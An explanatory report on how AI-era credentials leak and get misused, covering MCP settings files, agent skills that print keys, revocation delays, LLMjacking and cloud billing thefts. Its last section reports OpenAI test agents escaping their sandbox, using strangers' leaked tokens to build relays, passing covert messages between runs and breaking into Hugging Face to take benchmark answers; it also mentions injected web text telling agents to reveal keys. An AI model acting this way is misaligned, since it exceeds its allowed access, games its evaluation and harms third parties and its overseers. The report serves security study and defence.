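Agents need credentials for the services they use. Many connect to these services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard introduced in November 2024. The user lists the tools in a settings file, and the agent reaches each one through a program called an MCP server. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 88% needed credentials. More than half (53%) relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, where the user approves access and the program gets a token that can be limited and short-lived.

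Wiz and GitGuardian both found popular setup guides that tell users to put the key directly in the settings file. If the user publishes that file with the rest of a project, the key becomes public and stays in the repository's history. GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related settings files on public GitHub in 2025 and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked when it detected them. The most common were for search services, databases, and workplace tools such as Figma and Notion. GitGuardian recommends keeping these files out of repositories and loading the keys from a secrets manager. A database login that can only read one table would also limit what a thief could do.

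Companies that host MCP servers hold many customers' credentials in one place. GitGuardian's researchers found a flaw at Smithery, a popular host, that exposed a token with more permissions than it needed. Someone with the token could have run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers and taken thousands of customers' keys. A token limited to one server would have protected the customers of all the others.

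Agents' working folders can also contain credentials. Soon after the open-source agent OpenClaw became popular in January 2026, GitGuardian found more than 180 secrets in workspaces that users had made public. One, a Notion token, gave access to all of a healthcare company's internal documentation, and another gave full control of a financial company's computing cluster.

### Agent skills

A skill is a package of written instructions, often with code, that an agent loads to carry out a kind of task. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, an online marketplace. They used automatic checks to flag 3,156 as suspicious, then ran those with Claude Code on isolated machines containing fake credentials. After reviewing the results by hand, they concluded that 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, exposed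 credentials. Of these, 437 did so through a developer's mistake and 83 were malicious.

Only 107 of the skills contained hard-coded credentials, such as API keys, tokens and passwords. More of them, 352, mistakenly revealed sensitive information in logs or other output. When a developer prints a key while testing an ordinary program, the developer may be the only person who sees it. But agent software passes printed output to the model, so the key becomes part of the conversation and the agent may repeat it. One skill for Google's office software printed the tokens for the user's account. Agent software could prevent many of these leaks by removing recognisable credentials from the output before the model receives it.

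Chen and colleagues say that 466 of the skills leaked credentials during normal use, but their breakdown suggests the number is lower. The 466 include 237 skills that did not leak consistently in normal use but did leak when the researchers fed them hostile text, such as a web page telling the agent to reveal its key.

About 72% of the cases with hard-coded credentials showed signs of AI help in their commit messages. Chen and colleagues suggest that coding tools are spreading insecure habits, but they give no comparable figure for skills without leaks. The 72% may simply reflect how many people use AI tools to write skills.

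Developers fixed 91.6% of the hard-coded cases after the researchers reported them. The same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies of the repositories, which do not update when the original changes.

### Why the totals cannot be added

The counts measure different things, and several of them overlap.

| Source | Where | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitGuardian | Public GitHub commits in 2025 | 28.65 million | New secrets detected, not all tested |
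| GitGuardian | AI services, public GitHub in 2025 | 1,275,105 | Secrets detected, not all tested |
| GitGuardian | MCP settings files on public GitHub | 24,008 | Unique secrets, of which 2,117 worked |
| GitGuardian | Open GitLab servers and image registries | 80,000 | Secrets detected, of which about 10,000 worked |
| Wiz | Public code repositories | Hundreds | Secrets that worked |
| Demir and colleagues | About 10 million websites | 1,748 | Credentials that worked, for 14 services only |
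| Gorijala | One organisation's web applications | 113 | Applications with at least one working credential |
| Chen and colleagues | Sample of agent skills | 520 | Skills, tested mostly with fake credentials |
| Ayrey | Public Hugging Face datasets | 221,303 | Unique credentials that worked |

GitGuardian and Wiz could both have counted the same key in a GitHub notebook, and Ayrey could have counted it again if someone had copied the notebook into a dataset. The researchers also tested credentials at different times, so a key that worked in one study may have stopped working by the next.

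Totals from the same data can differ widely depending on whether they count every occurrence of a secret, each different secret, or only those that still work. In late 2025, the Shai-Hulud 2 malware spread through packages that JavaScript developers install and stole secrets from their machines. GitGuardian analysed the stolen data from 6,943 machines, 59% of which were automated systems for building and testing software. It found 294,842 occurrences of secrets but only 33,185 different ones, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Each working secret appeared in an average of about eight places on the same machine, including settings files and build output. The working credentials included 581 GitHub personal access tokens, but only 104 fine-grained tokens.

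## From leak to revocation

Before anyone can cancel a leaked credential, a scanner or a person has to recognise it, and someone has to tell the owner or the issuer. Some issuers then cancel it themselves, while others, including AWS, leave that to the owner.

A contractor for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, kept dozens of the agency's credentials in a public GitHub repository for almost six months, according to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026). They included keys to highly privileged accounts on Amazon's cloud for US government work. The contractor had switched off GitHub's block on uploading secrets, experts told KrebsOnSecurity. GitGuardian's automatic system then sent the contractor nine warnings and got no response, according to trackr.live (2026).

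The repository came down in May after people contacted CISA directly, as GitGuardian's *How we got a CISA GitHub leak taken down in 26 hours* (2026) describes. But the AWS keys worked for another 48 hours, according to Apostol's *CISA Contractor Exposed AWS GovCloud Keys in Public GitHub Repository, Report Says*. Ayrey's *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live* reports that a GitHub key with write access lasted longer and still worked two days after the press covered the leak. Keys with narrower permissions would have exposed less during the delay.

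### Blocking the upload

GitHub scans new commits as a developer uploads them. If it recognises a secret, it rejects the upload and shows the developer the type of secret and the line it is on. Microsoft's *Examine GitHub Push Protection* explains that this happens before the commits reach the online repository, so the secret never enters its history. The developer can remove the secret and try again before any stranger has had a chance to copy it.

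The block became free for all public repositories in May 2023 and has been on by default since 2024. GitHub says it has stopped millions of secrets since then. GitGuardian thinks the block is one reason the number of secrets per repository has stayed stable. Neither company can show how many blocked secrets would otherwise have become public and stayed usable.

Developers can override the block by giving a reason, such as that the secret is only for testing or that the match is a false alarm. GitHub's *Push protection is generally available and free for all public repositories* (2023) gives the example of someone who has to fix an outage quickly and plans to deal with the secret later. GitHub's *Enhanced push protection features for developers and organizations* (2023) says organisations can see how many secrets their own developers let through, but GitHub does not appear to have published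 an overall rate. According to cynarski.dev's *Push protection*, overriding the default block on personal accounts raises no alert unless the repository has its own protection switched on.

### What scanners miss

GitHub blocks only secrets that it can identify with few false alarms. It cites a 2023 comparison in which 75% of its scanner's alerts were correct, compared with 46% for the next-best tool. The 75% figure doesn't measure how many secrets the scanner missed, and a scanner can achieve it partly by ignoring strings with no fixed format, such as passwords.

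GitGuardian says that keys from newer AI companies are much more likely to get past GitHub's block, because GitHub needs time to add each new format. Its main example is the DeepSeek keys it found in 2025. Leaks of keys for other services that AI developers use also grew that year, about elevenfold for the database service Supabase and more than thirteenfold for Brave's search service. GitGuardian doesn't break these figures down by whether GitHub could recognise the keys, so they don't show which service's keys GitHub misses most often.

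The number of services makes it hard for any scanner to keep up. GitHub's *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* counted more than 200 types of token from over 180 companies, whereas GitGuardian has seen keys for more than 1,270. Scanners that test credentials also need a separate test for each service. GitGuardian found that a security team that dealt only with credentials it could test would ignore 46% of those that GitGuardian's own product rates as critical. The problem also affects Hugging Face, which emails owners only about credentials that pass a test.

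Scanners can also miss credentials because they search in the wrong place. Gorijala tested nine scanners on 194 credentials in one organisation's web applications. The best scanner that only read the files found 36.6%, and the best that could examine a running application found 77.8%. All nine missed 27 credentials (13.9%) that a manual review found. Gorijala acknowledges a "developer-author conflict of interest".

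### How soon strangers try a leaked key

When a secret gets past the block, the owner may have only minutes to act. The Morning Paper's *How bad can it git?* (2019) describes a study in which researchers uploaded made-up secrets to GitHub and found them through search after a median of 20 seconds.

Researchers measure how soon strangers use exposed keys by planting working AWS keys in public and recording each use. ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* (2024) lists such tests going back to 2020. Two security companies, Clutch Security and Cybenari, compared a wide range of sites. Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) reports Clutch Security's results, and ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* reports Cybenari's fastest times.

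| Where the key was | First use in Clutch Security's test | Fastest use in Cybenari's test |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Within minutes | 127 seconds |
| Docker Hub (container images) | Within minutes | 6.9 days |
| PyPI (Python packages) | Within hours | 119 seconds |
| npm (JavaScript packages) | Not used | Under 60 seconds |
| Pastebin (text snippets) | Within hours | 50 minutes |
| GitLab, Reddit, Stack Overflow | 1 to 5 days | No figure |
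| An ordinary web server | Not tested | 47 hours |

The two tests agree on GitHub but give opposite results for npm and Docker Hub. A single automated searcher can determine the result at a site, so the times for sites other than GitHub are a rough guide at best.

Other tests also found quick use on GitHub. Entro Labs left keys on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit, and strangers first tried them after 17 minutes on average and nine minutes at the fastest. Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild* reports that the intruders checked what the keys permitted and tried to run AI models. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* describes a test in which the company planted keys in one public repository on each of three code-hosting sites, GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket. The company recorded 43 uses on GitHub and two on GitLab in the first hour, but nobody used the Bitbucket key for 48 hours. Truffle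 Security attributes the difference to how easily programs can follow new code on each site.

*Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) describes a June 2026 test by Codatus, a company developing a product that warns teams about changes to repository settings. Codatus put one AWS key in each of 75 private repositories and made them public for between 60 seconds and 12 hours. The first outside use of a key came after six minutes. Of 139 uses in total, 38 came after Codatus had made the repository private again.

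Most of these uses did no harm. One operation made 126 of them and only checked that the keys still worked, while a computer running a secret-scanning tool made eight. The other five came from one machine that also listed what was in the account. SANS Internet Storm Center also planted keys on GitHub and got alerts within minutes, but almost all the attempts came from one company. "First use" in these experiments can therefore mean either a security company's check or a theft.

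Thieves clearly used some exposed keys. KrebsOnSecurity (2024) reported that the security company Permiso planted a key on GitHub in 2024, and that within minutes someone was using it to run a service that offers AI sex chats.

CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) describes planting AWS keys in settings files on an AI server open to the internet. In six cases, someone used a key between 30 and 105 seconds after an intruder read the file; in a seventh, it took 37 minutes. These times don't include the wait before an intruder arrived, so they can't be compared with those for GitHub. Some of the machines that used the keys had never visited the server, which suggests that the intruders passed the keys on. One group of these machines was still trying a key 17 hours after the server shut down.

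Planted keys can also fail to detect some thieves. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that attackers can easily link a planted key to the AWS account behind it. Truffle Security says some automated searchers recognise planted keys and avoid them, so a planted key may have been found even if nobody has used it.

### Warning the owner

GitGuardian emails developers when it finds a secret in their public commits, and sent 2.5 million of these warnings in 2025. The best evidence on what warnings achieve comes from Demir and colleagues, who sent 9,746 emails about the working keys they had found on websites. More than half bounced, but the researchers reached 1,727 sites.

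Within two weeks of the warning emails, the number of exposed keys on the sites fell by half, from 1,405 to 706, but the number that still worked fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. The starting figures differ, probably because some services blocked the researchers' tests. Without a warning, only about 10% of exposed keys disappeared in the first month, so the emails probably helped, though the researchers didn't leave a group of owners unwarned for comparison.

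After almost six months, 660 of the keys still worked. By then, the number of exposed keys had risen again to 1,019, which Demir and colleagues attribute to sites accidentally republishing them. About 55% of the AWS keys stopped working within two weeks, but only one Telegram key and one key for the link-shortening service Bitly did.

Warnings had less effect in Truffle Security's study of GitLab and Bitbucket. In autumn 2025 the company found about 22,000 working secrets on the two sites and reported them to their owners and to partner companies. Six months later, 80.9% still worked. One possible reason is that Demir and colleagues wrote to organisations about keys on their live websites, whereas many of the secrets in old repositories may belong to people who no longer maintain the project.

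### Cancellation by the issuer

GitHub also reports the secrets it finds in public code to the companies that issued them. Hundreds of issuers take part, including AWS, Google Cloud, Meta and OpenAI, but their responses differ. Unkey, which manages API keys for developers, revokes the token and then tells the user, according to GitHub.

AWS instead puts a leaked key in "quarantine", which blocks some actions but leaves the key working. In Codatus's test, AWS applied the quarantine between 4.5 and 9 hours after exposure, long after the first outside use. SC Media reported that AWS took several weeks to do so in Permiso's test, although it had sent a warning on the first day, and that the quarantine at the time didn't stop anyone from running AI models. The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* says the quarantine still permits many damaging actions.

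Owners don't always act when AWS quarantines a leaked key, which restricts what the key can do. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) examined 7,590 leaked keys that still worked in August 2026 and found 929 in quarantine. Of these, 112 had a version of the quarantine that AWS stopped applying in 2023, so they had kept working for about three years after AWS flagged them.

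Full revocation has worked better. GitGuardian and Google matched leaked private keys to the certificates that prove a website's identity to its visitors. Anyone with such a key could intercept the site's traffic. GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 affected organisations, and fewer than 10% responded. The researchers then told the issuing authorities, which revoked all the certificates.

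Truffle Security also found that AWS keys on GitHub were about four times as likely to be revoked as those on GitLab and Bitbucket, and it attributes this to GitHub reporting leaked keys to their issuers. AWS doesn't cancel the keys itself, so the reports can only have helped by getting owners to act. Differences between GitHub's users and those of the other two sites may also explain some of the gap.

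Automatic revocation can be faster than any thief in the GitHub tests. Truffle Security built a check that revokes a GitHub token as soon as it finds one in an upload, and in a demonstration the token stopped working after 12 seconds. The check relies on GitHub letting programs revoke its tokens, which not every service does. Revoking a token also breaks any software that was using it. Some credentials, such as the password to a company's own database, have no outside issuer, so only the owner can change them.

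### How long leaked credentials keep working

Nearly 70% of the credentials that GitGuardian confirmed as working in 2022 still worked in January 2025, and just over 64% still worked in January 2026. Only about one in twelve of those that worked in January 2025 had stopped working a year later, so owners who haven't revoked a credential after a few years seldom do.

Leon's *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked* describes how Truffle Security tracked 10,000 secrets on public GitHub for a month. After 31 days, 74% still worked, and developers who did revoke a key usually did so in the first three days. The study doesn't establish the "never" in the title, because tracking stopped after a month.

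Truffle Security retested 10,616 AWS keys that had become public between August 2022 and August 2026 and found that 88% still worked. Of the 2,903 working keys whose creation dates it could read, half were more than five years old. Those ages are measured from when the keys were created, not from when they leaked, and they exclude keys that owners had already revoked.

Demir and colleagues found that keys on websites had been visible for an average of 12 months, and the longest for 60. They took keys that worked in September 2025 and looked for them in older copies of the same pages. The average is too low because it excludes the time the keys stayed up afterwards, but it also excludes keys that leaked and disappeared before September, which probably raises it because many of them would have been visible only briefly.

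In 2025, an employee of Elon Musk's AI company xAI left a key on GitHub that worked for two months, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025). Anyone who found it could have queried private models that seem to have been made for internal data from companies such as SpaceX and Tesla. A key limited to one public model would not have given that access.

### Leak rate and lifetime

The number of leaked credentials that work at any time is roughly the number leaked each month multiplied by the average number of months they stay valid. If a company leaks ten a month and they last 24 months on average, about 240 work at any time. If they last one month on average, about ten do. To get down to ten by preventing leaks alone, the company would have to go from ten leaks a month to five a year.

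This assumes that the leak rate and the average lifetime stay steady. The average also depends heavily on the credentials that nobody cancels. Suppose the company cancels nine out of ten after a month but overlooks the tenth, which works for 20 years. The average lifetime is then about 25 months, and the company would eventually have about 250 usable leaked credentials. Credentials that expire automatically avoid this problem.

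Cutting a key's lifetime to a month would help against people and agents that find old keys in repositories, datasets and copied files, but it would not stop someone who tries a key six minutes after it appears.

### Why owners do not revoke

Many owners don't revoke leaked keys because they don't know about the leak. Truffle Security says this is the most common reason, and 39 of the people who replied to Demir and colleagues hadn't known their keys were public. In the GitLab and Bitbucket study, 63.7% of developers had not tried to fix the leak.

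Others try to fix the leak without revoking the credential. In 33% of the repositories with working credentials, the developer had replaced the credential in the latest version of the file, but the old one remained in the repository's history. In another 2.3%, the developer had deleted the repository or made it private. Deleting or hiding the repository can make matters worse, because the owner may no longer be able to see which credential leaked.

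Owners who know they should revoke a key may be afraid of breaking something. GitGuardian notes that one credential may be in build systems, container images and several repositories, and that other teams and suppliers may also use it. If no one has a list of these places, doing nothing can seem safer than revoking the credential. Demir and colleagues found that the most popular websites revoked keys less often than moderately popular ones, and suggest this is because more systems depend on their keys.

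Sometimes the person who leaked the credential can't revoke it. Truffle Security notes that many developers don't have permission to revoke the service account credentials they work with. With contractors, it can be hard even to tell whose credential it is. GitGuardian found 1,834 critical or highly sensitive leaks by developers linked to 13 consulting firms, which hold credentials for many clients.

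Some leaked keys belong to projects that their owners have forgotten. Among the AWS accounts whose spending Truffle Security could read, the median bill for July 2026 was three cents, too small to remind most owners of the project. Nine of the accounts had spent more than $10,000. Only 9.5% of the accounts whose budget settings it could read had a spending alert, which might tell an owner that someone else was using the key.

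A few owners leave keys public on purpose. One told Demir and colleagues that its AWS key could only add data to a single stream, and that it monitored the stream for junk and unexpected costs. Another had disguised its key so that scanners wouldn't flag it.

Making leaked credentials easier to replace may persuade more owners to act. When GitHub revokes a token, it emails the owner a link for creating a new one. GitGuardian recommends storing credentials in one central place that programs read from and replacing them automatically, so that owners don't have to track down every copy, but its report doesn't measure how well this works.

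## What a stolen compute key allows

A working key may give a thief machines to run code on, paid access to an AI company's models, or stored data, which can include more credentials. Many keys give access to more than one of these.

### What an ordinary key permits

What a thief can do with a stolen key depends partly on the provider's default settings. On Modal, a serverless provider, a human member's token by default lets a thief run programs at the customer's expense and use them to load the credentials the customer has stored there for other services, while a new service user's token gives no access. An intruder doesn't need a token if a customer has left an application open to anyone, as a Modal customer had in the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion.

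A new user in a customer's AWS account has no permissions until an administrator grants some, so what a stolen access key allows varies from key to key. Some users have full administrator rights, and Truffle Security found 768 corporate keys with those rights when it checked leaked keys in August 2026.

Google Cloud's API keys had looser defaults. *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, by Leon, explains that a new key worked for every service switched on in the same project unless the owner restricted it. For years Google told developers that these keys were not secrets, and developers followed its instructions to paste their Google Maps keys into public web pages. But if a colleague later switched on Gemini, Google's family of AI models, in the same project, anyone with the old maps key could also run Gemini and read files the owner had uploaded for it. Google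 did not warn owners of the change.

Truffle Security searched a November 2025 archive of the web and found 2,863 working keys that had gained this access. Some were Google's own, including one that had been on a public page since at least February 2023, before developers could use Gemini. Leon reports that Google first called the behaviour intended, then accepted in December that it was a bug and began blocking exposed keys from Gemini. A key restricted to maps would not have gained this access.

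A notebook's access depends on where it runs. A Google Colab notebook can read only the stored keys its user selects, but a notebook on a machine in a general cloud account has the permissions of whatever service account or role the customer attached to the machine. (A role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on temporarily.) On Google Cloud, this may be the highly privileged default service account. A notebook used only to analyse one table may therefore let anyone who can run code in it start machines, read all stored files or create new keys.

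### Stolen access to hosted models

Thieves were already running AI models on other people's accounts in 2024. In May of that year, the cloud security company Sysdig described intruders who had stolen cloud credentials from a server with a known security flaw and tried to use them to run Anthropic's Claude models. The intruders meant to sell access to other criminals while the account's owner paid. This practice became known as LLMjacking, after large language models (LLMs).

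Sysdig estimated that heavy use of a stolen key could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. In September 2024, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* said that newer models could cost two or three times as much, and CyberInsider reported over $100,000 a day. These figures are estimates, not bills that victims received.

At first, thieves needed an account whose owner had already enabled the models. By the middle of 2024 they were enabling models themselves, according to CyberInsider, and Sysdig recorded more than 85,000 requests on July 11 alone. Most people seem to have used the stolen access for entertainment. About 95% of the prompts that Sysdig analysed were role-play. Consistent with this, someone used a key that Permiso had planted that year to run a sex-chat service. Other buyers wanted to get around bans and sanctions.

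Attackers now also use resold access in cyberattacks. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said attackers were combining automated hacking software with cheap open models or "illegal API resellers" (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). It did not say whether the resellers had stolen the access they sold. Ending the resale would not end the attacks, because attackers can run open models instead. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike said even older open models work well enough for many of them.

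The NCSC also said that AI can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Ordinary search programs already found planted keys that quickly on GitHub, so agents probably make more difference in places that few such programs scan.

### Mining on other people's machines

Thieves can also make money without finding customers by mining cryptocurrency on stolen machines. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a campaign against several of its customers that began on November 2, 2025. The thieves had keys with close to full administrator permissions. They checked how many machines each account was allowed to start and tested their permissions without starting any. They had miners running within ten minutes of getting in.

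The thieves set up groups of machines, including some with GPUs, and configured each group to grow from 20 machines to as many as 999. When the groups reached the account's limits, the thieves started more machines individually to use up the remaining allowance. They also switched on a setting that protects machines from accidental deletion, so the owner had to switch that setting off before shutting the miners down.

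AWS doesn't say how much the victims lost or how long the mining lasted in any one account. The Hacker News (2025) described the campaign as ongoing in December, about a month after it began. AWS recommends temporary credentials and narrow permissions. A credential that expired after an hour would still have given these thieves time to start their miners, but a key without permission to start machines would have been useless to them.

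Someone could also mine at other people's expense without stealing a key. Replicate charges visitors for running an app, so Gu and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer could use the visitors' machines for mining. They don't report finding an app that did this, but they found 27 apps with backdoors, hidden code that gives an outsider access. Some of these had been online for more than a year. Apps that train models carry a further risk because they use the visitor's credentials to save the finished model to the visitor's account.

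### An AI-assisted intrusion

Later that month, an intruder who appears to have used AI broke into another AWS customer's account. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes the attack, which Sysdig observed on November 28. The intruder found a working test key in public storage that held data for AI models. The key let the intruder read information across many AWS services and change the code of serverless functions, which are small programs that AWS runs on demand.

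One of these functions ran under a role with administrator permissions. The stolen key had no such permissions, but the intruder used it to change the function's code and make it create a new key for an administrator. This took eight minutes from the theft of the first key, including a failed attempt with a user whose name wrongly suggested administrator rights. The intruder could not have done this if the function's role had permitted only what the function needed, or if the stolen key had been unable to change that function.

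With administrator access, the intruder copied stored secrets, logs and internal files. They also checked that the victim was not logging AI model use, then ran nine models, including some from Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek. Brucato and Clark don't say what this cost.

The intruder then tried five times to start one of AWS's most powerful GPU machines, but AWS had none available. The intruder instead started a less powerful machine with eight GPUs, at $32.77 an hour, and shut it down after five minutes. This cost the victim less than $3, but a month would have cost about $23,600. Brucato and Clark could not establish why the intruder stopped, or whether the plan was to train a model or to sell the computing time.

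The evidence for AI use is indirect. The intruder's code referred to an Anthropic repository that does not exist, and the intruder tried to enter accounts whose numbers were invented, such as a run of consecutive digits. Language models often make up details like these. Brucato and Clark also point to the intruder's speed, but the miners earlier that month were about as fast, and AWS says only that they used scripts. It isn't clear how many decisions a model made and how many a person made.

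Revoking the test key would not have ended the intrusion, because the intruder had made new keys for four existing users and created a new administrator. The intruder had also set up the GPU machine to run a notebook server that anyone on the internet could reach without an AWS key. After a theft like this, the owner has to revoke the leaked key and also look for unfamiliar users, keys and machines.

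Other organisations may have similar storage. The Cloud Security Alliance cites a 2025 report by the security company Tenable on organisations that use Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. Tenable found that 14% of them had not explicitly blocked public access to at least one storage area for training data. Those areas were not necessarily public, but 5% of the organisations had at least one with overly broad permissions.

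### Bills for stolen Gemini keys

Neither AWS nor Sysdig published a victim's bill, but several Gemini customers have made theirs public. The largest, about $82,000, went to a team of three developers in Mexico who usually spent about $180 a month. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that the team asked Google for relief and said Google had offered none. According to Techzine, most of the charges came from two Gemini models, one for images and one for text. It is unclear how the key leaked.

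Four other customers described thefts on Google's developer forum. *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike* describes a key that the customer created during a Google training session and never shared. In *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, a build tool had copied the key into code that every visitor to a website could read. The other two keys were for Google Maps. One belonged to a family tyre shop in Brazil, according to *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*. The other was almost eight years old, according to *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*.

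| Key | When | Bill | How long the misuse lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in a training session | Late 2025 | $6,909 | About a month |
| Developers in Mexico | February 11–12, 2026 | $82,314 | Up to two days |
| Copied into a website's code | April 28, 2026 | About $6,000 | About 40 minutes |
| Tyre shop's maps key | June 2026 | $14,000 | Not stated |
| Maps key from 2018 | 2026 | About $19,000 | Not stated |

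The victims reported these losses themselves, and they wanted refunds. People with small losses are also less likely to post, so the sums aren't typical. Still, they show how fast a thief can spend, since the owner of the key in the website's code lost about $150 a minute.

Victims can't count on a refund. Google's support staff told the owner of the training-session key that Google generally treats any use as valid unless its own error caused it. The owner of the 2018 key was still waiting for a decision after two months.

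According to the tyre shop's post, Google required customers to restrict all unrestricted keys by June 19, 2026, nine days after the shop lost its money. This should stop maps keys from running Gemini, but it does not protect keys meant for Gemini.

### Quotas and spending caps

A quota limits how many machines an account can run or how many requests it can send. A thief gets the owner's quota, which for an established customer may be much higher than a new customer's. The miners on AWS checked their victims' quotas first and then used them up. In the AI-assisted intrusion, the intruder couldn't get the GPU machine they wanted because of a shortage, not because of a quota, and another thief might find one available.

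Limits on requests can reduce a loss without preventing it. The owner of the training-session key counted more than a billion requests. Google refused 99% of them, but the rest still cost $6,909.

A spending cap limits the bill directly. Google introduced monthly caps on Gemini accounts in April 2026, according to a notice quoted in a customer's complaint about them, Donald, in *Why "[Billing Update] Gemini API usage tier updates and billing caps"*. Google's *Billing* lists a cap of $250 a month for a new paying customer and $2,000 for one who has paid $100. Once a customer has paid $1,000 and 30 days have passed, the cap rises to between $20,000 and $100,000 or more. Google raises the cap automatically, and a stolen key is subject to whatever cap its owner has reached.

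The cap therefore depends on how much a customer has paid in total, not on how much they spend each month. A team that spends $180 a month passes $1,000 in its sixth month and then gets a cap of at least $20,000, more than 100 times its usual bill. A $20,000 cap would have saved the developers in Mexico about three-quarters of their loss, but a $100,000 cap would not have reduced it at all.

Customers can also set a lower cap for each project. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* says that these caps take about ten minutes to work and that customers pay for anything spent in the meantime. Ten minutes would have cost just under $300 at the average rate of the February theft and $1,500 at the April rate. A $200 project cap would have cut the February loss from $82,314 to about $500, and the April loss from $6,000 to about $1,700. Google warns that long-running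 tasks, such as agent sessions, can also go over the cap.

A thief who has only a Gemini key can't change the cap, but someone who takes over the account of a project's owner, editor or administrator can raise it. If a thief reaches the cap, Google pauses Gemini in every project on the same billing account until the start of the next month, which can shut down the victim's own service.

Prepayment can set a tighter limit. Google now starts new Gemini customers on prepaid billing by default, and all their keys stop working when the balance reaches zero. A customer with $10 of credit can lose little more than that, although billing delays can push the balance below zero. If a customer turns on automatic top-ups, a thief can keep spending unless the customer also limits the top-ups.

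On AWS, an organisation with several accounts can block those accounts from starting certain machines or running certain models. Brucato and Clark note that a rule against running a model applies whatever permissions the caller has, so the intruder's administrator rights would not have overridden it. The intruder would have needed control of the organisation's main account to remove such a rule, and they tried and failed to enter that account.

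### Payment checks and billing alerts

Checks on new customers do little to stop someone with a stolen key, because the owner has already passed them. A person or agent opening a new account would have to provide a means of payment and build up a payment history, but a thief uses the owner's. Some Claude models on AWS also required customers to accept an agreement before using them, and in the November intrusion the intruder accepted it for the victim.

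A billing alert tells the owner about unusual spending but doesn't stop it, and it may come too late. The tyre shop's charges took ten hours to appear, and Google says its graphs of total costs can take up to 24 hours to update. Even a prompt alert would have given the April victim only minutes to act. Alerts are more useful against slow thefts, such as the one that lasted a month. But few owners of leaked AWS keys seem to have them, and a thief with administrator rights could switch them off.

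Providers sometimes act faster than owners. Google's automatic systems suspended the April victim's project shortly after the spike, but the thief had already spent about $6,000. The project had been idle since November, which probably made the theft easier to detect.

Victims who reported how long the misuse lasted gave figures from about 40 minutes to about a month. These thefts all produced large bills, which gave the owners a reason to look. A thief who only copies stored data or credentials may add almost nothing to the bill, so the owner might not notice for much longer.

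## The credentials used in the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. They used credentials that strangers had leaked, flaws in Hugging Face's software, and more credentials they found once inside. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. During the test, the agents got out of their test environment and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions and tried to take them instead of solving the tasks.

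Hugging Face issued a statement on July 16, 2026 and a technical timeline on July 27, and OpenAI followed with a technical report in August. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the timeline's summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13. Hugging Face recovered the actions from logs the agents had left on an outside machine and compared them with its own records, while OpenAI could study the test runs themselves. The two companies' accounts sometimes differ by hours on when similar events happened, but they agree about most of the credentials.

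Agents working on separate tasks left messages for each other in an internal OpenAI system meant for distributing software, so many agents could use a credential that only one had found. Most of the messages were about tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed.

### Six exposed tokens in May

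OpenAI's agents had already used leaked Hugging Face tokens two months earlier. On May 13, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that was missing from its task. It had limited access to the web, and when its searches failed, it used a user's publicly exposed token to look for the file on Hugging Face.

On May 26, other agents found six exposed Hugging Face user tokens and used them to create a repository. According to OpenAI's list of events, at 20:04 UTC they wrote a file to a repository linked to one user's account, and 11 minutes later they used the same token to request a new private dataset. At 20:49 they set up a hosted app that fetched web pages, and five minutes later they were using it to search Google for a file they had tried to download from Hugging Face. By 21:08 they had applied for access to two restricted benchmark datasets and were using a second person's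 account to set up another such app.

An app like this acts as a relay. Its requests reach other websites from Hugging Face's machines, and anyone who investigates will find the app in the account of someone who had nothing to do with it. The agents could build it because at least some of the tokens had permission to create repositories and apps. With a read token, they could have downloaded the owner's files but not set up a relay.

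OpenAI doesn't say where the agents found the six tokens. It has no evidence of a connection to the July intrusion, and the agents involved were doing unrelated research. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised messages and noticed some forbidden internet access. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

### The Modal customer's application

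In July, the agents ran much of the intrusion from an application on Modal, a serverless compute provider. The application belonged to a Modal customer who had set up a version of CyberGym, an older benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley group that also developed ExploitGym. The application compiled and ran code that people sent to it. On July 9, the agents took full control of the container it ran in. They then used the container to send requests to other services and to pass data and results to agents in other test runs.

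It is unclear whether the agents needed a credential to attack the application. Modal's *a note on the hugging face agent incident* describes it as open to the internet without authentication, as does the main text of OpenAI's report. But according to the report's list of events, at 03:32 on July 9 an agent shared a CyberGym API key and instructions for attacking the application. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, a summary of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, the software developer Willison (2026) mentions "a weak API key".

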